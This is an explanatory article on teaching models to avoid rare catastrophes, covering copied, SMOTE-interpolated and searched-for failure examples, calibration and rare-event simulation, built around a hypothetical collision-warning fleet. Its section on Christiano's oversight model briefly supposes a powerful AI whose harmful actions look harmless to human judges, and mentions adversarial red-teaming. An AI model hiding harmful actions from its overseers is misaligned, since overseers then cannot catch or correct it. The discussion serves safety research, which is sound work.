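# Teaching Models About Rare Catastrophes: Copied, Synthetic and Searched-For Failure Examples

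## Rare catastrophes and three ways to add examples of them

In machine learning, developers fit a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, which works well when examples are plentiful. But some of the failures people most want to prevent are rare, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a diagnostic program missing an aggressive cancer. A catastrophe is a failure so severe that even one in deployment is unacceptable. A failure example is a training example that shows a catastrophe, or a situation in which the model would cause or miss one. Developers often have a handful of failure examples and sometimes none. They can copy the ones they have, make new ones from them, or search for situations that produce a failure.

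A hypothetical fleet of cars has 200,000 recorded drives, 20 of which ended in a collision. In 18 of these the car ran into the vehicle ahead, and in 2 it hit a pedestrian. Rear-end and pedestrian collisions are two failure modes, or groups of failures with the same cause or form. The developer wants a warning model that uses sensor data from partway through a drive to estimate the probability of a collision. The base rate is how often the catastrophe occurs in the conditions where the model will be used. If the recorded drives are typical of those conditions, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 for all collisions and 1 in 100,000 for pedestrian collisions, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

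Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more selective set. A held-out test measures the model on examples the developer kept out of training. Rarity makes testing harder too, because a held-out set of a random tenth of the fleet's drives contains two collisions on average, and about four times in five it contains no pedestrian collision.

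### Why ordinary training neglects one case in ten thousand

A warning model that never sounds an alarm is right about 199,980 of the 200,000 drives, an accuracy of 99.99%. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) write the average error as R = Σ p(z) · r(z) in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, a study of models that plan walking routes through city streets. Here p(z) is how often a kind of situation occurs and r(z) is the model's mean error in it. For the fleet's collisions p is 0.0001, so going from missing every collision to catching every one lowers the average error by 0.0001. Cutting the error rate on ordinary drives from 1% to 0.98% lowers it by twice as much, so training that minimises R favours that improvement over catching every collision.

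Medical imaging researchers call the same effect hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can reach high overall accuracy and still miss a rare, aggressive cancer subtype every time. Reporting errors separately for each group exposes the problem, but standard leaderboards rarely do.

Developers usually train models on small random batches of data. With 256 drives to a batch, one pass over the fleet's data takes 782 batches, and at most 20 of them contain a collision. Liu and Feng's 2024 paper *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* describes this problem in terms of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. It defines the rarity of an event with probability P as r = −log₁₀ P, so r is 4 for the fleet. Suppose that ordinary drives contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the typical size of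 a drive's contribution does not depend on whether it is dangerous. Then a gradient estimated from all sampled drives has at least 10ʳ times the variance of one that ignores the ordinary drives, here a factor of 10,000. The first condition fits the paper's own application, in which simulated road users are trained to provoke accidents. It fits the warning model less well, because that model needs ordinary drives to learn when not to warn.

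Another reason not to keep only the 20 collisions is that near misses, where the car got out of trouble, are also useful rare events. Liu and Feng (2022) make this point in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the argument. A model trained only on crashes has no examples of success in the same situation. Liu and Feng add that progress makes the shortage worse, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

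In experiments, networks learn rare cases later than common ones. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, cut one class of a ten-class image collection to 50 pictures and left 45,000 in the other nine. The rare pictures were still about eleven times as common as the fleet's collisions. A standard image network got almost none of the 50 right for about 60 passes over the data. After it reached 90% accuracy overall, it needed nearly three times as much further training to reach 90% on the rare class. Larger networks shortened the delay but didn't remove it. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, found that performance on the minority class can get worse at first. Longer training is only a partial answer, because Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay on the training pictures,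 which a network can get right by memorising them.

### Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a setting in which a learner could avoid catastrophes without strong statistical assumptions. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. An oracle, which might be a safety analyst, should label a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations were plausible enough that the agent could be expected to handle them. For the fleet, a transcript would be a sensor record plus the warning model's output, and failing to warn of a foreseeable collision would count as catastrophic.

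The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the first real drive. In one version of the model, the agent first trains on a batch of episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty. In deployment, there is no time to consult the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript means failure. The two measures of the result are the probability of catastrophe and the reward the agent earns if none occurs.

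With unlimited access to the oracle, one could simply run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the agent causes no catastrophes. A competent learner will eventually reach that point. The number of environments is exponentially large, however, so Christiano proposed an adversary that tries to construct catastrophic situations and learns from its own successes and failures. If the adversary loses a set number of rounds in a row, the agent moves on to a real episode. The plan's weakness, as Christiano later explained, is that if the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, failures will occur in the real world that the adversary never found.

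The model assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. This is plausible only if the oracle judges decisions rather than outcomes alone, since no warning system can foresee a pedestrian falling from a bridge. The model also assumes that the oracle's judgments are correct. A powerful AI system's harmful actions might look harmless to a person, so Christiano wanted humans and AI to judge them together, as a team more competent than the system being trained.

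The assumption that matters most in practice is that training does no harm. It holds for recorded drives and simulators, but not for a car that learns on public roads. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues (2016) suggested having agents learn about danger in simulation and then act cautiously outside it. They expected some real-world exploration to remain necessary, because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly.

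In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the harmless phase. Any mistake in their model may be irreparable, but the agent can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class learnable by ordinary online learning, both the rate of questions and the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor fall towards zero. The proof assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Adding failure examples to a training set relies on much the same assumption.

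### Copying, making and finding collisions

Duplication means showing the model the same failure example several times, or giving it a larger weight in training. If the developer shows each of the 20 collisions 100 times, collisions rise from 0.01% of the training set to about 1%, and an average batch of 256 drives contains two or three. This keeps the model from neglecting collisions, but it adds no new situations. If the pedestrians in the two pedestrian collisions both stepped out at a marked crossing in daylight, the 200 showings of those collisions still include nobody crossing at night.

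Uniform copying also leaves rear-end collisions nine times as common as pedestrian ones. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had a similar problem when they trained a small model to grade chatbots on psychological safety. Adding failures without regard to kind disrupted the model's ranking of replies on individual criteria. Balancing the added failures by kind fixed the ranking, although the model still graded advice and boundaries slightly worse than the untrained model did. The evaluation relied on one psychologist's ratings, so the result is only suggestive. For the fleet, the same fix would mean copying each pedestrian collision nine times as often as each rear-end one, and so relying even more on two recordings.

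Synthesis makes new failure examples from known ones or from a description, without optimising towards a failure. Its simplest form is interpolation, which places a new example between two existing ones, as the widely used method SMOTE does. From rear-end collisions at 30 and 50 km/h, it might produce one at 40. The 18 rear-end collisions form 153 pairs, but the two pedestrian collisions form only one, so every interpolated pedestrian collision lies on the line between those two recordings. A point halfway between a rear-end collision and a pedestrian collision may describe an event that could not happen on a road.

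Unlike copying, rewriting and generative models can add new scenes, such as the pedestrian scene redrawn in rain or darkness, or a collision with a cyclist produced from a written description. They cannot show whether an invented scene would really have ended in a collision, or how often such scenes occur. Someone also has to think of a scenario before describing it to the model.

In targeted search, a program or a person optimises inputs or situations until a rare event occurs or the current model fails. Red-teaming is a form of targeted search in which people or models try to make a system misbehave. The fleet's developer could use a driving simulator and vary the traffic, the light and when a pedestrian steps out, searching for ever smaller gaps between the car and the pedestrian. This might turn up a child running out from behind a parked van, a case that nobody had recorded or thought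 to describe. The search cannot find hazards that the simulator leaves out. Searches for individual failures also tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

The developer also can't tell how common collisions are just by finding many of them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. To estimate frequencies from the found examples, the developer needs an importance weight for each one, which is its probability in the real world divided by its probability under the method that sampled it.

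### Rare events and model errors

A search can look for rare events in the world or for errors of the current model. For the fleet, a rare event is any situation that ends in a collision, whatever the warning model predicts. An error is a collision to which the model assigns a low probability, or a harmless drive that triggers the alarm. Collisions found by the search remain useful when the developer replaces the model, but errors are specific to one version, so the developer has to search for them again after retraining.

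Rare episodes and episodes that a model handles badly overlap only partly. Xia and colleagues scored recorded walks for rarity and, separately, for their route-planning model's error. Only 24.18% of the hard (high-error) episodes were rare, and only 14.48% of the rare ones were hard. These percentages are not quite consistent with the stated sizes of the two sets, but on any reading most of the model's large errors came in fairly common situations. A developer who collected only unusual scenes would miss most of these errors.

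They then fine-tuned the model on its hard cases and tested it on a separate set. The average error on hard test cases fell from 0.286 to 0.230 metres, but the error over all test cases rose from 0.094 to 0.121. When they added random ordinary cases to the training set, the errors were 0.217 on hard cases and 0.093 overall. Some improvement on the hard test cases was likely because they were selected using the original model's errors. However, fine-tuning on random cases alone only reduced the error on them to 0.277, so training on hard examples did help.

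Developers often combine these methods. A developer might search until the child behind the van appears, redraw the scene in different weather, and show the model each version ten times. The search finds the new failure mode, but the repetition brings back the risk that the model will memorise it.

### Coverage, overfitting and calibration

Coverage is the share of possible failure modes that the training examples represent. If cars could only collide with vehicles ahead, pedestrians, cyclists, crossing traffic and oncoming traffic, the fleet's 20 collisions would cover two of the five modes. Copying those examples would still cover only two. Nobody knows the actual number of possible modes. Amodei and colleagues note that designers can program an agent to avoid particular disasters if there are few of them and the designers know them all, but that these conditions are unlikely to hold for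 an agent that runs a power grid.

A model overfits when it learns the particular examples it was shown instead of what makes them failures. If both pedestrians wore red coats, the warning model may learn to give warnings about red coats. It would then do perfectly on every copy of the two recordings but miss a person in grey. Amodei and colleagues raise the same worry about artificial test environments, where an agent can overfit to catastrophes that are too idiosyncratic. The remedy is to test on failures that differ in kind from the training examples, which is hard to do with only two recordings.

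A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose the warning model gives 2,000 drives a probability of 0.5% and the other 198,000 a probability of 0.005%. If it is well calibrated, each group will have about ten collisions. Multiplying every probability by 100 would not change the model's discrimination, meaning how well it ranks failures above non-failures, because the ranking would stay the same. But the model would no longer be well calibrated, because only one in 200 of the drives marked "50%" would end in a collision.

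The decision threshold is the score above which the developer treats the output as an alarm. At a threshold of 0.1%, the original model raises an alarm on 2,000 drives and the inflated one on all 200,000. Raising the inflated model's threshold to 10% limits its alarms to the same 2,000 drives. Poor calibration therefore matters less to someone who only needs a ranking than to someone who must weigh a 0.5% risk against the drawbacks of braking. Those 2,000 alarms still miss about half the collisions, a false negative rate of about 50%. If both pedestrian collisions are among those missed, the false negative rate for pedestrian collisions is 100%.

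*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examines this gap in chest X-rays. In two large collections, the choice among training methods designed for rare findings did not determine which patients with such findings stayed below the threshold. The paper recommends reporting missed cases by patient group, together with the rule that turns scores into decisions. Adding examples can harm calibration in particular, because a model's confidence often follows the class frequencies of its training set, as *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) observes. If a developer raises collisions from 0.01% to 1% of the training set, the predicted probabilities of a collision will probably rise too.

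Different questions about these methods need different kinds of evidence. Mathematics can establish what copying or interpolation does to a model's probabilities under stated assumptions. Rare-event simulation can check whether a search recovers the true frequency of failure, provided the simulator is accurate. Benchmarks compare methods across many data sets. Controlled training experiments change only the examples, so they can attribute a difference in results to the method. Attacking a model again after training can reveal failures that remain. Deployed systems are exposed to the real base rate of failures, but their developers usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

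## What mathematics says about copied and interpolated examples

Showing the warning model a collision k times adds the same amount to the total training error as showing it once and multiplying its error by k, so both procedures minimise the same quantity. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) treats weighting and replication as equivalent for this reason. The path of training can still differ, because one collision with a weight of 1,000 produces an occasional very large step, while 1,000 copies produce many small ones.

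### How copying changes the predicted risk

Suppose that N drives share the same sensor readings and that a fraction p of them end in a collision. The original data then contain pN collisions and (1 − p)N harmless drives with those readings. If the developer shows each collision k times, there are kpN collisions, and their share becomes

p* = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is lowest when the model predicts exactly this share. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Copying raises the odds of a collision from p/(1 − p) to kp/(1 − p), so it multiplies them by k whatever the readings are. Solving for p gives a correction:

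p = p* / (p* + k(1 − p*)).

If k = 1,000 and the true risk is 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and the model predicts a risk of about 91%. Putting 0.91 into the correction gives 0.91 / (0.91 + 90), which is 1% again. For an average drive in the fleet, with a true risk of 0.01%, the model would predict about 9% before correction.

The drives stay in the same order, so in this idealised setting a developer who only wants more alarms could skip the 1,000 copies and lower the decision threshold from 50% to 0.1%.

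*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) gives a formula that shows the role of the threshold. Suppose that a single measurement follows a bell curve for harmless drives and, for collisions, another bell curve centred two standard deviations higher. At the fleet's base rate, even a classifier that knows both curves perfectly misses 99.98% of collisions if it sounds the alarm only above a 50% risk. Giving collisions and harmless drives equal total weight lowers the threshold, so the classifier misses only 16% of collisions but also sounds the alarm on 16% of harmless drives, or about 32,000 of them.

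Xia and Klusowski also use the odds formula in the opposite direction, to convert an ordinary model's predictions into those of a balanced one without copying any examples. This is risky with limited data, because multiplying the odds by 10,000 turns a tiny error in a tiny probability into a large one. For simple models, their bound on the error of the converted predictions is larger than their bound for rebalanced training by a factor of one over the square root of the base rate, which is 100 for the fleet.

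The correction works only if the model has learned p*. A network that has memorised its training collisions may assign each one a probability of 99.9999%, which the formula lowers only to 99.9% when k = 1,000. The developer must also copy every collision the same number of times. If each pedestrian collision appears 900 times and each rear-end collision 100 times, the odds rise by a factor between 100 and 900, depending on which kind is more likely given the readings. If the model predicts the two kinds separately, the developer can instead divide each kind's probability by its number of copies, then rescale all the probabilities, including that of a harmless drive, so that they add up to one.

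The formula also restores the risk at the original base rate, which may differ from the rate where the cars are deployed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) gives the general version, called prior correction, which compares the base rate in the training set with the base rate in deployment. If the fleet moves to a city where collisions are twice as common, the right k after 1,000 copies is about 500, assuming that collisions there look the same and differ only in how often they happen.

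### Why copies add no independent information

If 5 of the 20 collisions happened at night, the best estimate of the night-time share is 25%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If each collision then appears 1,000 times in the training set, a program that treats the 20,000 rows as independent would report a standard error of about 0.3 points. The true standard error is still about 10 points, because the rows describe the same 20 events.

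Xia and Klusowski prove a similar limit for classifiers trained on copies. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their guarantee for copying matches the one for training on 2N₁ examples from a balanced population, where N₁ is the number of real failures. For the fleet, 2N₁ is 40 drives. They copy failures by drawing them at random, and more draws only even out how often each failure appears. Once the fleet has enough copies for balance, this randomness adds about 4% to the relevant term of the bound, so further copying would barely improve the guarantee.

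Copying also magnifies mistakes. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis* notes that both weighting and random copying are sensitive to outliers among the rare examples. If one of the fleet's 20 collisions is really a sensor fault, it remains 5% of the collision data however many copies are made of each example. But copying can give it a thousand times the weight of a harmless drive with similar readings.

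### Why weights fade in networks that fit their training data

The weights on training examples matter most when a model cannot fit them all. A straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits best. A large network can often fit every training example, which leaves little to trade off.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weighting on networks that tell cats from dogs. They trained on 5,000 pictures of each animal, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test pictures that a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, networks trained with different weights classified about the same share as dogs and largely agreed on individual pictures. Flipping 5% of the training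 labels made no real difference to this result, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing pictures of one animal shifted the predictions towards the other, and weighting the remaining pictures to compensate did not shift them back. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale and saw the weights' effect fade after about 230 passes. In Vo's version, L2 regularisation helped when the classes were balanced but not when one was rare, as catastrophes are.

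This effect can take longer to fade than training lasts. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, which typically takes three or four passes through the data. Under the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Copying failures may therefore have a large effect in a short fine-tuning run, but the size of that effect depends on when the developer stops training.

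Once a classifier separates all its training examples, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its parameters. Let m be an example's margin, its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. At scale s, the example contributes roughly e^(−sm) to the loss. Multiplying this by a weight w has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln(w)/s. For a weight of 256, the reduction is 0.55 when s is 10 and 0.0055 when s is 1,000. As s grows, the boundary approaches the position farthest from the nearest examples on both sides, which copies don't change because they lie at the same points as the originals.

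Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that a weighted linear classifier ends up at the same boundary as an unweighted one if some boundary separates the data. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving it takes the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of 1,000. The weights can affect the result while training slowly converges. If no boundary separates the data, they also affect the final solution.

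In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) attribute the fading effect of weights to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They use a loss that falls with the margin m as 1/m^α instead of exponentially. Giving an example a weight of w then has the same effect as dividing its margin by w^(1/α), and this factor does not shrink as the parameters grow. For a linear model with far more variables than examples, they prove that the usual boundary gets at least one in eight balanced test cases wrong. With the new loss, the error falls towards zero as the data grow if the weight is about the cube of the class ratio, or about 1,000 for a ratio of 10 to 1.

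In experiments with image networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Weights can therefore keep their effect in large networks. However, these results only cover which class the model picks, so its probabilities may still be wrong.

### Interpolating between two collisions

SMOTE, which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, is the standard method of interpolation. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite it. Its rule is

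x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i).

Here x_i is a failure example, written as a list of measurements. The program picks x_j at random from the other failures closest to x_i, usually the nearest five, and draws λ at random between 0 and 1. The new point lies on the straight line between the two examples, and the program labels it a failure.

SMOTE can mislabel the examples it interpolates. A car braking at 8 m/s² from v m/s needs v²/16 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. Suppose that in one recorded collision, a car doing 30 m/s began to brake 50 metres from a queue of traffic but needed about 56 metres to stop. In another, a car doing 10 m/s began to brake 6 metres from a pedestrian but needed 6.25 metres. The example halfway between them is a car doing 20 m/s with 28 metres to go. It would stop in 25 metres, but SMOTE would add it to the training set as a collision.

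With the default settings, most points that SMOTE makes from the fleet's pedestrian collisions would mix the two modes in this way. There are only two pedestrian collisions, so at least four of each one's five nearest neighbours are rear-end collisions. The developer can avoid this by interpolating within each mode separately, but would then have only one pair of pedestrian collisions to work from.

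Interpolation also pulls examples towards their average. Suppose x_i and x_j are independent and some measurement has the same mean μ and variance σ² in both. For a fixed λ, the measurement at the new point still has mean μ, but its variance is ((1 − λ)² + λ²)σ². If λ is uniform between 0 and 1, each square averages one third, so the variance falls to two thirds of σ². If the measurements instead have a correlation of ρ, this adds ρσ²/3. Neighbours that resemble each other therefore lose less variance, and identical ones lose none.

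Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, derived the two-thirds result for data with thousands of variables and few patients, such as gene measurements. In their simulations, the independence assumption was realistic only for data with many variables.

The lost variance is a problem for classifiers that label a new case by its nearest neighbours. With d unrelated variables of variance 1, the average squared distance from a new case is 2d to a real failure but only 5d/3 to an interpolated one, or 600 and 500 for 300 variables. In Blagus and Lusa's simulation with 300 variables, the nearest neighbour of any new case was an interpolated member of the rarer class, even though the two classes did not differ. Such a warning model would predict failure for practically every drive. Reducing the number of variables before training largely avoided the problem.

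### What the theorems on SMOTE establish

Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov derived the first formula for the full distribution of SMOTE's points, which lets researchers compare it with the real distribution of failures. Elreedy and Atiya had already found in 2019 that the two distributions match less closely as the number of variables grows, and that classifiers trained with SMOTE do better when there are more real failures to start from.

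Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) proved in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that SMOTE's points follow the real distribution as the number of failures n grows to infinity, provided that the number of neighbours K becomes a vanishing fraction of n. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) calls such convergence central to understanding how well SMOTE works. But Sakho and colleagues also proved that each new point gets closer to the failure it started from as n grows, so with the default of five neighbours, SMOTE matches the real distribution in the limit by making near-copies of existing failures.

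How quickly this happens depends on the number of variables d, because the typical distance between a new point and its starting point is of order (K/n)^(1/d). Increasing the number of failures n from 20 to 2 million shrinks that distance by a factor of about 316 with 2 variables but only 1.8 with 20. A developer with 20 collisions is far from the limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the new points will be near-copies or have the right distribution.

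SMOTE also cannot create points outside the range of the data. If no recorded car was going faster than 30 m/s, no interpolated car will be either. The new points thin out near the edge of the range, because a point there needs two parents close to the same part of the edge. Sakho and colleagues proved that when failures fill a ball, the density of SMOTE's points falls to zero at the surface, even if real failures are as common there as anywhere else. The affected layer is very thin with five neighbours and many failures, but using more neighbours to get more varied points makes it thicker. This could matter for catastrophes because the most extreme recorded cases lie at the edge.

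*Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to SMOTE. It bounds the difference between a classifier's average loss on SMOTE's points and its average loss on the whole population of real failures. For n real failures, K neighbours and d features, the bound is of order n^(−1/2) + (K/n)^(1/d), apart from terms for the classifier's complexity. With enough failures, training on SMOTE's points is therefore nearly as good as training on new real ones. The bound is smaller for small K, which supports the usual choice of five.

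The proof assumes that the loss changes gradually from one point to the next and that real failures are not too sparse anywhere in their range. A failure mode that accounts for few of the failures makes them sparse in part of that range, which loosens the bound. Even without this problem, the second term shrinks slowly as the number of failures grows, which is discouraging for rare events. With ten variables and five neighbours, it is 0.87 for 20 failures and falls to 0.1 only at about 50 billion.

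Xia and Klusowski compare SMOTE with plain copying and find a similar term. Their bound for SMOTE is their bound for copying plus an extra error of order N₁^(−1/d). With one or two variables, the extra error shrinks at least about as fast as the rest of the bound, but with more variables it soon dominates. Unlike the bound for copying, the bound for SMOTE requires the loss to change gradually, which rules out decision trees and makes the bound nearly useless for large neural networks.

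A larger upper bound does not prove that SMOTE performs worse, so Xia and Klusowski also ran simulations. They drew both classes from bell curves, made one class nine times as common as the other and fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that suits such data exactly. SMOTE had the larger error in nearly all simulations, and its disadvantage grew with the number of variables. This is good evidence against SMOTE for simple models with many variables, but weaker evidence about large networks, which can memorise copies in a way logistic regression cannot.

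The same paper shows that, for generative models, the error added by using synthetic failures depends on the total variation distance between the synthetic and real distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases. A generator that keeps this distance small could therefore beat both copying and SMOTE, but to build one, the developer needs either many real failures or reliable outside knowledge of what failures look like.

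### Why the correction fails for interpolated examples

Uniform copying raises the odds by the same factor everywhere because it keeps the mix of collisions the same, but interpolation changes the mix. Let f(x) be the density of real collisions at readings x, and g(x) the density of interpolated ones. If interpolated collisions far outnumber the real ones and bring the total to k times the original number, the odds at x rise by a factor of about k · g(x)/f(x). The correction removes k but leaves g(x)/f(x), which varies with x and which the developer doesn't know.

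For example, suppose that some measurement follows a bell curve in real collisions, and that the interpolated ones follow a bell curve with the same centre and two thirds of the variance. The ratio of interpolated to real density is then 1.22 at the centre and 0.13 at three standard deviations of the real curve from it. Where the true risk is 1%, the corrected model predicts 1.2% for typical readings but only 0.13% for the extreme ones, so it understates the risk almost eightfold in the unusual situations that worry the developer most. Between two failure modes, the corrected model overstates the risk instead. The car that stops in time has no risk of a collision, but a model trained on SMOTE's points learns that it has some, and dividing the odds by k does not bring them to zero.

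Liu tried the correction on models trained with SMOTE and found no improvement in calibration. Liu hypothesizes that the changed mix of failures is the cause. The models in this test were poorly calibrated even without SMOTE, which may be part of the reason. Refitting the probabilities on held-out real data did improve calibration, but for the fleet this would mean setting aside some of the 20 collisions.

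### Failure modes that are not in the data

A random sample of 20 collisions has a 36% chance of containing no example of a failure mode that accounts for one collision in 20. For a mode that accounts for one in 100, the chance is 82%. Copying the sampled collisions cannot add the missing mode, and interpolation could add it only if an example of that mode happened to lie between two known collisions.

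If a generator never produces a type of collision that makes up 5% of all real collisions, the total variation distance between generated and real collisions is at least 0.05, however many examples it generates. Xia and Klusowski's theorem for generative models then cannot guarantee that the error of a model trained with the generated examples will approach that of a model trained on a truly balanced sample.

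These guarantees also cover only average performance, so a model can meet them and still miss every collision of a rare kind. The theorems assume that future failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Those on SMOTE also require examples made of continuous measurements, so they don't apply directly to text, where a point halfway between two sentences has no obvious meaning.

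## How rare-event simulation searches for failures

A search can find failure modes that no recorded drive contains, if the developer has a simulator in which failing does no harm. Suppose collisions happen on 1 drive in 10,000 and the fleet's warning model misses 1 collision in 100. One simulated drive in a million then ends in a collision without a warning, and these are the failures the developer wants to find and count.

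### The cost of random sampling

The simplest method is to simulate N random drives and divide the number of failures by N. If the true failure probability is p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives a relative error of about

1/√(Np).

When the failure probability p is one in a million, a million drives produce one failure on average. An estimate of p from that many drives has a relative error of 100%, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Cutting the error to 10% takes 100 million drives. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, the developer needs three million drives without a failure.

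In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car with noisy sensors that had to cross an intersection without hitting another vehicle. When both vehicles started on the same road, 707.2 million simulations produced 1,028 collisions, a rate of 1.45 in a million with a relative error of about 3%. Simulating this scenario and three easier ones took three weeks on a computer cluster.

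Testing for rare failures on real roads is prohibitively expensive. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. Its engineers would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to learn whether it was worth deploying.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator, then corrects for their increased frequency. Each simulated drive x has an importance weight w(x) = r(x)/q(x), where r(x) is its real-world probability and q(x) is its probability under the sampling method. To estimate the real-world failure rate, the developer adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the total number of simulated drives. The estimate is right on average because a drive that the simulator produces 1,000 times too often counts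 for a thousandth as much.

Suppose every unwarned collision involves a child running out from behind a parked van. A child runs out this way on 1 drive in 100,000, and one in ten of those drives ends in an unwarned collision, so p is one in a million. The developer sets the simulator to include the child in half of all drives. Each drive with the child then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and each other drive has a weight of about 2. In 1,000 simulated drives, about 500 include the child and about 50 fail. The estimate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, which is one in a million, with a relative error of about 14%. Random sampling would need about 53 million drives to reach the same relative error.

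The ideal method would sample only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every weight would then equal p, and a single drive would give the exact answer, but the developer would have to know all the failures in advance. In practice, the developer often controls only the starting conditions of a drive, and the rest is random. Uesato and colleagues show that the best sampling probability is then proportional to r(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the chance of failure from starting condition x. A start with a 4% chance of failure should be oversampled twice as much as one with a 1% chance.

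### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method looks for a good sampling distribution by trial and error. The developer chooses a family of distributions, such as bell curves over the car's speed and the moment when a pedestrian steps out. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 drives from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Keep the 100 that came closest to a failure.
3. Refit the distribution to those 100, using importance weights so that plausible drives count for more.

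After several rounds, most of the retained drives are failures. The method is called the cross-entropy method because its refitting step minimises the cross-entropy between the ideal distribution and the chosen family.

The resulting distribution can be no better than the best one in the chosen family. If pedestrians are in danger when they step out very early or very late, a single bell curve must centre either on one of these times or between them, where nothing goes wrong. In the intersection scenario with 1.45 collisions per million, Wang and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method with a bell curve generated no collisions. The real collisions there were widely scattered, with no dominant pattern.

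### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Let d be the smallest distance between the car and any other road user during a drive. To reach a collision, d must first fall below some moderate distance, then below a shorter one, and so on. The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the one before. One in a million is six steps of one in ten:

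0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

The developer starts with 1,000 random drives and finds the distance that only 100 of them got below. The program replaces the other 900 with copies of those 100, then makes small random changes to the copies, such as a slightly earlier step off the kerb. It rejects any change that takes a drive above that distance, and accepts the others with probabilities that keep the different kinds of drive in their real proportions. The next stage starts from the resulting 1,000 drives. This version of the method is adaptive, meaning that the program uses the drives at each stage to set the next distance.

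If the changes are large enough to make the copies independent, the relative error after six stages is √(6 × 0.9/100), or about 23%. Splitting needs about 51,000 drives to reach this accuracy with ten rounds of changes at each stage, while random sampling would need 18.5 million.

The method depends on near misses leading towards failures. A fault that makes the warning model crash at one exact speed may have no visible effect at neighbouring speeds, in which case the intermediate levels don't lead the search to it. Each stage also discards nine tenths of the drives, so a failure mode that looks harmless early on can be lost before the last stage.

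### Adaptive stress testing and diffusion models

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a program that learns by trial and error to earn a reward. At each step of a drive, the adversary adds a disturbance, such as an error in the car's estimate of another vehicle's position. The reward for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less probable disturbances earn less. If the drive ends without a collision, the adversary receives a large penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. The total reward is therefore highest for the most probable set of disturbances that causes a collision.

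Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into examples like those in their training data. To sample failures, the developer generates a batch of disturbances, runs the simulator on each, and trains the model on those that came closest to a collision. The model then generates a more dangerous batch, and the developer repeats the process with a stricter standard until most of the model's disturbances cause failures or it stops improving. Unlike a bell curve, a diffusion model can represent many separate failure modes.

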